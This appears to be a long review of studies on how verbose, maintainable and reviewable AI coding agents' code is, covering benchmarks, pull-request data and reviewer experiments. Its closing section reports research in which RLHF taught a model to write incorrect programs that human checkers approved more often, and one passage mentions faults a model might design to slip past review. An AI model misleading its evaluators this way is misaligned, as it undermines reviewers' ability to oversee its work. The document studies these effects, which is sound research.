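On a later leaderboard from Snorkel AI, GPT-5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all have a strict solve rate of 14.80% at medium reasoning effort, but their verbosity scores are 0.319, 0.218 and 0.229 respectively. GPT-5.5 has the lowest erosion, at 0.494 compared with about 0.70 for the others. The two newer models write less repetitive code but put more of their logic into big functions, and a reader could reasonably prefer either style. At the highest effort setting, Astra's verbosity drops to 0.158 and its solve rate rises to 16.33%, while Claude Opus 5.5's verbosity drops from 0.347 to 0.240 and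 its solve rate falls slightly.

### Asking for tidier code

An obvious remedy is to ask. The SlopCodeBench team tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt tells the agent to avoid oversized functions, unusual defensive checks, single-use variables, heavy nesting and comments that a person wouldn't write. The "plan-first" prompt tells it to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy up. The anti-slop prompt had the larger effect on quality:

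| Model | Verbosity | Erosion | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.46 → 0.31 | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

Verbosity fell by 28% to 36% and erosion by 34% to 58%. Summaries of the benchmark that put the improvement at "up to a third" are about right for verbosity but too low for erosion. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's code was only slightly more redundant than the average human project, and it was less eroded. So a good part of the 2.3-fold gap comes from what the agents were asked to do.

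The prompts lowered initial verbosity and erosion but had little effect on how fast they grew. Both still rose from checkpoint to checkpoint, except that with the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4's code improved over the run. One would expect this pattern if the prompts change how an agent writes new code but don't make it reorganise old code.

The strict solve rate fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with plan-first, and each checkpoint cost 12.1% more on average. Most of the drop in solve rate came from GPT-5.5, which went from 29 solved checkpoints to 18 with the anti-slop prompt. This is weak evidence that tidiness makes agents less accurate, because under the strict count one early mistake also fails every later checkpoint of that problem. But scores on the core tests, which don't have this knock-on effect, also fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points for all three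 models.

### Five agents' pull requests

The amount of code agents write differs much more in real projects, where people choose both the agent and the task, than on benchmarks, where every agent gets the same work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by five commercial agents with 4,027 by people. All of the pull requests come from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars and date from December 2024 to July 2025.

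| Author | Pull requests | Median changed lines | Median share of comment lines | Reverted within 90 days of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 63 | 0% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 61 | 0% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 76 | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 96 | 4.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 495 | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 52 | 0% | 11.5% |

Claude Code's median pull request was five to eight times as long as those of the other agents. Its pull requests also waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the others. Line by line, the code was much more alike. Kraishan measures the differences with epsilon squared, which is roughly the share of variation explained by author group. It was 0.097 for the share of comments, 0.013 for nesting depth and 0.011 for branch density. Even for comments,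 where the agent made the most difference, it left about nine-tenths of the variation unexplained.

Dividing follow-up work by size can also mislead, because it makes a longer pull request look better even when the total follow-up is about the same. Claude Code's pull requests had the least follow-up work per line, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. At those rates, a 495-line change by Claude Code would have about two and a half later commits, and a 52-line change by a person would have nearly three.

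The study can't show that Claude Code needed 495 lines for the same task that Codex completed in 63. Claude Code's users may have given it whole features while Codex's users gave it small repairs, which would produce the same difference in line counts. Those counts also include tests and documentation. The Claude Code sample has only 459 pull requests, compared with 21,799 for Codex, and may reflect an unusual group of early users. All five products have changed models since the study.

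### How many tests an agent writes

Tests are one possible reason for a long pull request, and agents differ greatly in how many they write. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and asked three agents to write new ones. The agents all worked on the same programs, so differences in the task can't explain why some wrote more tests than others.

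Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, typically wrote over seven times as many tests as the projects' developers had. The averages are much closer, at 299 tests for Claude Code and 263 for the developers, presumably because a few projects with very large human test suites raise the developers' average without affecting the typical project. In the Python projects, developers averaged 679 tests and Claude Code 514, while in the C++ projects developers averaged 49 and Claude Code 219. Overall, Claude Code wrote about one and a half times as many lines of test code as the developers, 2,277 against 1,485. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote only 47 tests and 536 lines.

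The extra tests did some good. Pasternak and colleagues planted small bugs in each program, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and counted how many the tests caught. Claude Code's tests caught 81.8%, Codex's 72.4% and the human-written tests 62.5%. On a list of unusual inputs that good tests should try, Claude Code's tests scored 88.5%, Codex's 71.8% and the human-written tests 46.1%. Claude Code wrote about four times as much test code as Codex and caught about nine more of every hundred planted bugs. Some of its tests were wasted, since about 13.5% still passed when the functions they were meant to check had been emptied out, compared with 8.1% of Codex's and 10.7% of the human-written tests.

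*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* found that changing how many tests agents wrote had no significant effect on whether they resolved an issue. The tests instead help whoever changes the program later, and a reviewer has to decide whether they are worth reading now.

### Passing solutions to the same task

A fair comparison of code size has to hold the task fixed and leave out failed solutions, because a program that does half the job is naturally shorter. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) found that models that solved more tasks generally wrote more lines, but the results for correct solutions alone qualified this pattern.

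Agents sometimes write less code than people do for the same task and sometimes more. *PROBE* (2026) found that generated code was generally shorter than the human reference and, except in Python, simpler. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuilt whole programs in a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. The result can reverse with the kind of task, even for the same agent. *MemRepair* (2026) describes an agent that repairs security flaws. On large C++ projects, its successful patches averaged 24 lines, while human patches averaged 70 and often included clean-up. On memory-safety bugs, the agent averaged 17 lines and people averaged 10, because the agent tended to add extra checks.

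The best evidence comes from *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), which studied 7,660 test-passing patches that 18 models wrote using the same agent program, GitHub's Copilot CLI. Of these patches, 6,728 solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 932 solved tasks from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally fixed the issue. This ratio compares the agents' fixes and tests with the developers' fixes alone. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09. When Goel and colleagues also excluded documentation, comments, formatting and configuration, it fell to 0.86, so the typical model wrote slightly less functional code than the developer. Most of the extra lines were useful tests. In a smaller experiment with planted bugs, the agents'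 added tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, while the projects' existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

The researchers also tested whether the code was necessary, which length alone doesn't show. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the tests. A block counted as needed if the tests failed without it. Suppose a shipping patch has three blocks: the free-shipping rule, a check that rejects negative totals and a line that writes to a log. If the tests cover only the rule, the other two blocks count as unneeded. By this standard, an average of 11% of the agents' code and 14% of the developers' code was unneeded.

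Models with nearly the same pass rate differed considerably:

| Model | Tasks solved | Code lines per developer line | Unneeded code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.82 | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 1.32 | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 1.36 | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.86 | 7.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.4% | 0.84 | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 76.4% | 0.72 | 7.1% |
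| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.74 | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.0% | 1.15 | 12.7% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved almost the same share of tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. The gap remained on tasks that every model solved. Of the 39 pairs of models whose pass rates were within three points of each other, 19 differed clearly in how much of their code was needed. Across all 18 models, the correlation between pass rate and how much of the code was needed was −0.10, so on these tasks a benchmark score is almost useless for predicting superfluous code.

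These results make it less likely that the 495-line pull requests come from a general tendency of Claude models to write long code. On identical tasks, all the Claude models in the study except Haiku 4.5 wrote less code than the developers. These are newer models in a different agent program, so the evidence isn't conclusive, but larger assignments and added tests are a more natural explanation. Writing many tests isn't a fixed trait either. Claude Opus 5 wrote far more than GPT-5.6 Sol when the task was only to write tests, but on bug fixes, tests and other extras seem to have made up a larger share of GPT-5.6 Sol's patches than of Opus 5's.

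Whether agents or developers write more superfluous code depends on what counts as superfluous. Tests don't cover everything a developer wanted, and 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed what the program does on some input. Goel and colleagues therefore tried a second standard, which also accepts a block if it makes the program behave as it does with the developer's own patch. The unneeded share then fell to 3% for developers and 7.5% for agents, reversing the original ranking. This standard favours developers by construction, because their own patch is the reference. Under a third standard, which accepts any block that changes behaviour, agents did better by 0.8 percentage points. The differences among models are more reliable than the comparison between agents and developers.

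On DeepSWE's longer tasks, 58% of the extra material was code and 26% was tests. About 20% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, close to the developers' 21.5%. But the models that solved more tasks also left more unneeded code, with a correlation of −0.59 between pass rate and necessity.

### Repairs with a known minimum

Developers' patches are an imperfect baseline, because developers also write more than they need to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by planting one or two small bugs in each of 400 short, working Python functions. Reversing the bugs is then a known minimal repair of at most two lines.

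One function had a single wrong line. Among the models whose five attempts to fix it all passed the tests, the median repair ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines. GPT-5.4's 60-line repair checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve, none of which the tests required. This case was extreme, but the pattern was general. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort fixed 82% of the functions, and its passing repairs exceeded the minimum by more than four times as much as Claude Opus 4.7's.

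When Zhu and colleagues added a request to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell by about a third and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. The SlopCodeBench prompts lowered the solve rate, but those agents were building programs from scratch. In a function with one planted bug, nearly every line is already correct, so an agent that changes less has fewer chances to break something.

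The software around the model can also affect patch size. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared two agent designs running the same models. SWE-Agent, which lets the model choose its own steps, produced longer patches across several files, partly because it added tests. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence, produced short patches in a single file. In Goel and colleagues' comparison of current products, however, switching the agent program hardly changed the share of code that was needed.

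Removing unneeded code from a finished patch works only partly. Only about 4% of the unneeded code in the SWE-bench patches was left over from debugging, and the agents wrote most of it as part of the fix. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each piece of a finished patch and drop what they couldn't defend, the models removed 36% of the unneeded blocks, but about a third of what they dropped was needed. Deleting every block that the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests passed without removed 67% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of the deletions were mistakes, and 11% of the patches stopped solving the task.

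## Readability and maintainability

Readability and maintainability, unlike line count, depend on the person or agent who has to work with the code. Readability requires a correct reading, because a reader can find code pleasant and still be wrong about what it does. Maintainability also depends on the change being made. The same program may need only two new lines for one feature and a rewrite for the next.

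### Short, long and clear code

Suppose the shop now charges 8 on orders under 10, 5 on orders from 10 up to 50, and nothing from 50 up. An agent could write the whole rule as one expression:

```python
return (8, 5, 0)[(total >= 10) + (total >= 50)]
```

Each true comparison counts as 1, so the sum is the number of thresholds the order has reached. The program uses this number to pick a charge from the list, where positions count from 0. An order of 20 has reached one threshold, so its charge is the one in position 1, which is 5. The expression is correct and very short, but a reader has to work all of this out to understand it. The same rule with two `if` statements takes five lines, and most programmers could read it at a glance.

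Long code can be easy to read. If the shop ships to 60 countries, the agent might list a rate for each:

```python
RATES = {
    "Austria": 7,
    "Belgium": 6,
    "Denmark": 9,
    # 57 more countries
}
```

The full table has more than 60 lines, but anyone who understands one entry understands them all. The table is easy to update if Denmark's rate changes, but someone has to revise every entry if the shop also starts charging by weight.

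Readable code can also be hard to change. Here are two ways to look up a country's rate:

```python
def country_rate(country):
    return RATES[country]
```

```python
def country_rate(country):
    return RATES.get(country, 0)
```

The first function raises an error if the country isn't in the table, and the second returns 0. They are equally short and about equally clear. Both give the same result for all 60 countries in the table, so both pass any test that uses one of those. Then the shop asks for checkout to show "We don't ship there" for all other countries. A developer who expects an error adds a few lines that catch it and show the message. This works with the first function, but the second never raises the error, and a parcel to Brazil ships free. The developer has to trace the problem back to the 0 and then check whether other parts of the program now depend on it.

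*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. An agent was adding GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether software builds have succeeded. The application can contact GitLab with or without an access token. It is written in Swift, where a question mark after a type means that the value may be missing, and the compiler forces programmers to handle that possibility. The agent left out the question mark, declaring that a token would always be there. When this later caused a compiler error, the agent filled in an empty string wherever the token was missing.

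The application then worked, and each line was easy to read. But an empty string now meant "no token" in one part of the program, while the rest used Swift's standard way of marking a missing value. Every caller of the function needed the same workaround. The right fix was to add the question mark. Doernenburg presents this as an anecdote, and the agent ran an old model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the same job, but Doernenburg still didn't consider its code high quality.

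### Measuring readability in people

Researchers measure how readable code is to people in three main ways. They ask comprehension questions, such as what the tangled shipping function returns for an order of 1,200, and they time the answers. They also ask people to rate how easy the code is to understand.

Ratings are the easiest of the three to collect, and one influential definition of readability relies on them. According to *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025), Buse and Weimer define readability as "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand". A function that most people rated as easy and then misread would still be readable by that definition.

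Ratings are also easy to sway. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), developers saw a supposed comprehensibility score next to each piece of code. The score strongly affected their ratings of the code but had no detectable effect on how quickly or correctly they answered questions about it.

The time people take to answer questions about code can also mislead if researchers ignore whether the answers are correct. Someone might glance at the tangled function and quickly give the wrong answer that an order of 1,200 ships free. Measuring the time to a correct answer avoids this problem, but that time still depends on the reader's experience and familiarity with the subject. A fair experiment therefore has to assign code to people at random or have the same people read both kinds.

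### How well automatic scores track understanding

Experiments with people are slow, so developers would like a program that scores readability from the code alone, but simple scores have done poorly. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* reports that Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 metrics against the time and correctness of 63 developers' answers, and none correlated significantly with comprehension. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) reviews other attempts with similar results, including an experiment with graduate students that found no correlation between software measures and comprehension. In another study, line count was the metric that correlated least with readers' concentration.

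Cognitive complexity, the metric in that paper's title, has done somewhat better. It adds points for each loop or condition that interrupts the flow of the code, and extra points when one sits inside another. The paper pooled about 24,000 measurements of how well people understood 427 pieces of code. Higher complexity went with longer reading times and worse ratings, but the results for correct answers were mixed. The score is therefore a much better guide to how much effort code takes to read than to whether readers understand it correctly.

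Combining several metrics helps, but not enough to replace human readers. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* cites a model by Lavazza and colleagues that predicts comprehension time with an average error of about 30%. The paper argues for predicting which of two pieces of code people will find easier to understand. This is a simpler problem, and solving it is enough to compare the readability of two passing solutions.

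Size and complexity scores don't account for meaning. If a developer renames `shipping_fee` to `f` and `total` to `x`, the function keeps its four lines and single condition, but a reader can no longer tell what it is for. SlopCodeBench's verbosity and erosion scores have the same limitation, so while they are good evidence that code is repetitive or concentrated in big functions, they are only weak evidence that people will misunderstand it.

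### Whole programs in a few long files

Less code is also not necessarily easier to check when an agent writes a whole program, because the agent can organise the code differently as well as write fewer lines. *ProgramBench*, published in May 2026, gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent had the documentation and a copy of the program that it could run but not look inside. It had no internet access and chose the language, files and functions itself. The hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, compared only what the new program and the original did, so they didn't favour any internal structure.

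No model passed all the tests for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Within a week, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, reported that GPT-5.5 had fully solved one program at two reasoning-effort settings, once in C and once in Python.

In the 207 of 1,800 runs that passed at least 75% of their tests, the agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. The agent's program was shorter than the original in 85% of these runs. The agents also split their code into far fewer files, with a median of 3 compared with 15. Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful programs had a median of 44 functions, compared with 182 in the originals, and its functions were 46% longer on average. GPT-5.4's had a median of 9 functions, compared with 88 in the originals, but its functions were only 8% longer.

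These programs must be shorter partly because they lack features, since they could fail up to a quarter of their tests. If length were proportional to the share of tests passed, a program that passed 75% would need about 2,300 lines, still nearly twice the agents' median. But the proportion may not hold, because the last few tests often concern rare cases that take a lot of code. The benchmark's creators also warn that the share of tests passed is an unreliable guide to how much of a program works. In a sample of 100 programs, the tests ran about 80% of the original code on average, and an agent could omit whatever the rest does without failing a test.

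Language choice probably contributed as well. Agents used Python in 36% of runs, while almost all the originals were in Rust, Go, C or C++, which usually need more lines for the same job. Separating these causes would take complete solutions in the original languages, and the study had none.

A reviewer reading the whole program would probably prefer 1,173 lines to 3,068, but one checking only how it handles dates might prefer the longer version if it has a file called `dates`, because the shorter version would require searching through one big file. *ProgramBench* didn't test either version with human readers, so it can't show which is easier to check. It does show that a shorter program can be made up of longer pieces.

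### The same change on human and agent code

Maintainability is easier to test directly, because researchers can ask for a change and see whether it works. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a procedure called CodeThread. CodeThread starts from an issue in a benchmark such as SWE-bench. The researchers empty the functions involved but keep their names and inputs. A language model writes a description of what the functions should do, and an agent fills them in again.

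The codebase now has two versions, one with the original human functions and one with the agent's. Both pass the tests of existing behaviour, and the issue is still unsolved in both. The same agent then tries to solve the issue in each version, and the benchmark's own tests grade the results. Since the agent, the issue and the tests are the same, any consistent difference in the results should come from the functions the agent started with.

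The researchers used 1,377 tasks in ten programming languages and four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Of these tasks, 406 produced a usable pair of versions for all four models. Added together, the results on those tasks are:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on agent code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | 47.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 46.1% | 0.0 |
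| GLM 4.7 | 52.2% | 42.6% | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53.4% | 47.3% | −6.2 |

The average drop was 5.5 points. The largest drop for any model on a single benchmark was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5 lost 12.5 points on a benchmark of new features, but that is only two of 16 tasks. The drop averaged 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

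Each agent attempted each task only once per version, so some outcomes were due to chance. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. It succeeded on the human-written version in 64.3% of these cases and on the agent-written version in 35.7%. If authorship made no difference, we would expect an even split, so the effect is probably real, but it has many exceptions.

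Patel and colleagues compared the two starting versions on cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, number of executable statements and Halstead volume, a measure of size based on counts of operators and values. They call the last two "verbosity", although both measure total size rather than redundancy. None of the four measures predicted which version would be the better base, but the estimates were imprecise, so a moderate effect is still possible.

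Changes to input validation and error handling did predict the outcome. In these cases, the agent's function rejects an input that the human one accepts, silently substitutes a default as in `RATES.get(country, 0)`, or treats an error differently. Such a change multiplied by 1.83 the odds that the human code would be the better base, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. A language model identified the changes, and a human check of 50 labels confirmed 48 of them on this point.

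In one C program, a human-written function returned 0 to signal to the rest of the program that an operation had failed. The agent's version checked the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the message and continued. In a TypeScript program, the agent disabled a menu option under some conditions, and clicking it no longer opened a dialog box. When the agent later added another option, it disabled that one in the same way, and all nine new tests failed. Both programs had passed the earlier tests.

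The agent also tended to do better with the human code when its later change to the agent code was larger than its change to the human code. The larger change could just as easily be a result of a poor starting point as a cause of failure. Most of the difference in results remains unexplained. Patel and colleagues examined 262 cases in which the agent had failed only on the agent code and that code differed meaningfully from the human version. A language model attributed the failed test to the code difference in 54 cases (20.6%) and classified the failure as unrelated in 195.

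CodeThread may also measure things other than maintainability. The two starting versions can behave differently on inputs that the existing tests don't try, so some of the agent code may contain faults that the later tests exposed. In other cases the agent may have made a reasonable choice that differs from the original. The later tests come from a project built around the human functions, which gives those functions an advantage.

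People rewriting the functions from the same description might have made similar choices, but the experiment did not include such a group. The researchers also had to discard agent versions that already solved the later issue. In a bug-fix task, the developer's original code contains the bug by definition, so this step can remove exactly the cases in which the agent wrote better code than the developer.

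### Clean and messy versions of the same program

In another experiment from May 2026, Trivedi and Schmitt tried to change only the form of the code (*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*). They built six pairs of codebases. The two versions in each pair had the same architecture, outside libraries and external behaviour, and passed the same tests or slightly adapted ones. The versions differed in cognitive complexity and in how many rule violations SonarQube, a code-scanning program, found.

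Agents created the messy version in three pairs by taking a clean codebase and copying logic, adding unused code and merging small functions into large ones. In the other three, they created the clean version by tidying a messy codebase. The two versions often differed greatly. In one pair, SonarQube found 94 problems in the clean version and 2,825 in the messy one.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version. The instructions described only what the program should do, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. It passed nearly the same share of hidden tests on both versions, 91.3% on clean code and 92.1% on messy code.

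Clean code did save effort: the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens (the small units of text that language models process) and produced 8.5% fewer. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Results varied widely around these averages. Of the 27 tasks involving the parts where the versions differed, 16 needed fewer input tokens on the clean code and 11 needed more. Even across ten attempts at the same task on the same code, the highest input token count was typically about two and a half times the lowest.

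The tasks may have been too easy to show an effect on the pass rate, since an agent that already passes over 90% of the tests has little room to improve. Trivedi and Schmitt also work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, and they chose both the codebases and the tasks. The company has an interest in showing that clean code helps, so the unchanged pass rate is more convincing than the savings.

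Breaking up big functions helped in some tasks and not in others. In one codebase, the clean version replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that each passed the work to about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed and used 35% fewer input tokens. In another, the cleaning moved the surrounding code into helpers but left the main logic alone, and token use rose by 8%. Trivedi and Schmitt also cite an experiment by Le and colleagues in which GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising code fell from 87.3% to 58.7% when uninformative names replaced the originals.

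Together with CodeThread, these results suggest that agents can work around untidy code with modest extra effort, but have more trouble with code that does something unexpected when an input is missing or an operation fails. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so this interpretation is plausible but not established. It also may not apply to people, because an agent can reread a file ten times for a few cents, while a person would run out of time or patience.

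### When people maintain the code

*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a preregistered, two-phase experiment with 151 participants, most of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, different developers changed the resulting code without AI. They took about as long whether or not the first developers had used AI, with no statistically significant difference.

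This is reassuring about AI assistants, but less so about agents. The developers in the first phase could direct the assistant and fix what they disliked before handing the code on. An agent that works alone for hours gets no such correction. The experiment also used one small feature, not a codebase that agents had been extending for months.

Data from real projects cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tracked over 1,000 files and about 3,200 changes in 100 popular projects. Developers changed AI-written files less often than human-written ones. The most common changes to AI-written files extended features, while changes to human-written files were mainly bug fixes.

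Fewer changes could mean that the AI-written files had fewer faults, that people gave agents less important work, or that people avoid changing code they don't understand. Sawada and colleagues found that people made the large majority of the changes to AI-written files, so it matters how easily people, not only agents, can maintain such code.

Automatic scores don't clearly rank AI-generated code above or below human code. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found that code from three AI models was generally simpler and more repetitive than human code, which had more maintainability problems. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) examined AI-generated code that projects had adopted. This code was similar in structure to human code, but it had more comments, and other files reused it less.

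Less reuse can create work that these scores don't measure, because whoever changes a duplicated calculation has to find every copy. This extra work may not appear until several releases later. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a plan for a study of how technical debt builds up in AI-written code, notes that existing research focuses on short-term characteristics and that the long-term effects are poorly understood.

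## Whether a reviewer can find what is wrong

Code that people find readable and easy to change can still contain a fault that nobody notices before the merge. Auditability is how well reviewers can catch such faults. To measure it, researchers take code whose faults they already know, give a reviewer a fixed time to examine it, and count the faults the reviewer finds and the false alarms.

### Recall and false alarms

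Suppose a pull request contains ten known faults, and a reviewer reports eight problems, six of them real. Recall is the share of known faults that the reviewer finds, which is 6/10, or 60%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are right, which is 6/8, or 75%. Both measures are needed, because a reviewer who objected to every line would have perfect recall but useless reports. Experts also object to a lot of acceptable code, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had previously merged.

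Both figures depend on the reviewer and the time limit as well as the code. A maintainer with ten years' experience will find more than a newcomer, and anyone will find more in a day than in ten minutes. A fair comparison of two programs therefore requires equally skilled reviewers and equal time.

This property matters most for oversight because human approval protects a project only if the reviewer would have refused a bad change. If 100 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault and reviewers catch 60% of them, 40 faulty changes are merged. If the code becomes more tangled and reviewers catch only 30%, 70 are merged, even though the code passes the same tests and a person still reviews every change. The average catch rate can also be too optimistic, because a reviewer who catches most ordinary bugs may do much worse on a fault that a person or model designed to get past review.

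### Readable code with faults that reviewers miss

Suppose the shop starts selling gift vouchers. One file subtracts the voucher from the order total, and another passes the result to the plain four-line shipping function. A customer who buys goods worth 60 and redeems a voucher for 20 now pays for shipping, because the function receives a total of 40. The shop meant its free-shipping threshold to apply to the price of the goods. Both files are easy to read, and each line looks natural. A reviewer can find the fault only by opening both files and knowing what the shop intended.

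A reviewer can also miss a fault within a single function. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed five Python functions with one planted bug each. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, Claude found all five in every run. With less familiar subject matter, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model family. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, the reviewer missed this, complained that the function assumed sorted data, and then declared the code correct.

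Some faults consist of something missing, so a reviewer has no wrong line to find, even when it is clear what the code does. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) followed a healthcare platform that its operator, who had no formal software training, built with coding agents. She could open a page in a test version of the site and see whether it worked, but she couldn't see whether a backup was usable. Several of her monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so a check that had stopped running was left out of the total.

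The operator learned to recreate a known failure on purpose and see whether the matching test failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. This applies the idea of measuring a reviewer's recall to a test. The case involves one operator and one platform, and Ferris and Bonilla don't claim to have shown that her checks reduced the number of defects or made the platform secure.

### Conventions that tools enforce

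Developers can try to make faults easier to notice by restricting how anyone may write the code. In *Steerability via constraints*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Winninger (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer. Winninger prepared two versions of a Python program of about 500 lines that runs a small benchmark on language models. Both versions had the same structure and the same behaviour on the benchmark.

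One version followed Python's loose defaults, and the other followed strict conventions that automatic tools enforced. For example, functions in the strict version had to declare the exact types of values they accept and return, and the program checked those declarations as it ran. Rules that no tool could check were written in comments beside the relevant code instead of in a separate document. Each version contained 11 planted flaws that neither the tests nor the automatic tools caught.

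The reviewer was Gemma 4 e4b, a small open model from Google. It examined one function at a time in several passes, each with a single question, such as whether the function did what its name and description promised. In half of the conditions it also received the output of a lookup tool, a 200-line program that shows the declared inputs, outputs and descriptions of the other code that a function relies on. The model found this many flaws:

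| Version of the code | Without the lookup tool | With the lookup tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 9 of 11 (81.8%) |
| Enforced conventions | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 11 (90.9%) |

The rise from 54.5% to 90.9% combines the effects of two changes. The conventions alone exposed three more flaws, the tool alone exposed three, and the two together exposed four. Of those four, two were exposed by either change, one only with the tool, and one only with the conventions. All four spanned several files or broke a rule that applied to the whole program. Neither change made any difference for flaws confined to one function or one file.

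When given the conventions, the model sometimes reported violations in sound code. Every report on the ordinary code was correct, but precision fell to 88.9% with the conventions alone and 95.7% with both aids. The lookup tool seems to have helped the model check suspected violations.

Eleven flaws are too few to show how large the effect is. With both aids, the model found the same six flaws it had found with neither, plus four more, so the whole improvement comes from those four. If the aids did nothing and each change in the results were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. An earlier attempt, with eight flaws and one general prompt per function, had the opposite result. The model found five flaws in the ordinary code without the tool and only four with both aids. Winninger's explanation is that the small model tended to stop after the first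 striking problem, and the extra material made this worse.

The conventions also gave the reviewer more information. The material for an average function grew from about 1,300 characters to 6,000 with both aids, and included rules that some of the flaws broke. Part of the gain may therefore come from putting the rules next to the code, which a team could do without strict declarations. Human reviewers might benefit less than the model because they can open another file or remember a project's rules, or more because they get tired of looking things up. Winninger didn't test them, and the program was small and artificial.

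### People searching for faults

To test directly whether shorter code is easier to audit, researchers could take a short and a long program that behave identically, put the same faults in both, randomly assign each reviewer to one of them and give everyone the same time. They could test the effect of AI authorship in a similar way, using AI-written and human-written solutions to the same task. No experiment of either kind appears to have been published, although the case for training AI models to write reviewable code depends more on measuring how well people find known faults than on any other measurement. Such an experiment would be quite feasible. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of faults found, researchers would need roughly 350 independent attempts per version to find a fault.

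The closest experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compares programs from the same AI model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ten students with Python experience judged whether the model's solutions to difficult programming problems were correct. They had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests.

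In a pilot study, people had relied heavily on a few simple tests, about 2.4 per program. Wen and colleagues imitated this hurried checking in the training reward, which was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. Training hardly raised the share of programs that were correct, but it raised the share that the students approved by 14.3 percentage points. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after, even though they spent slightly longer on each of the later ones.

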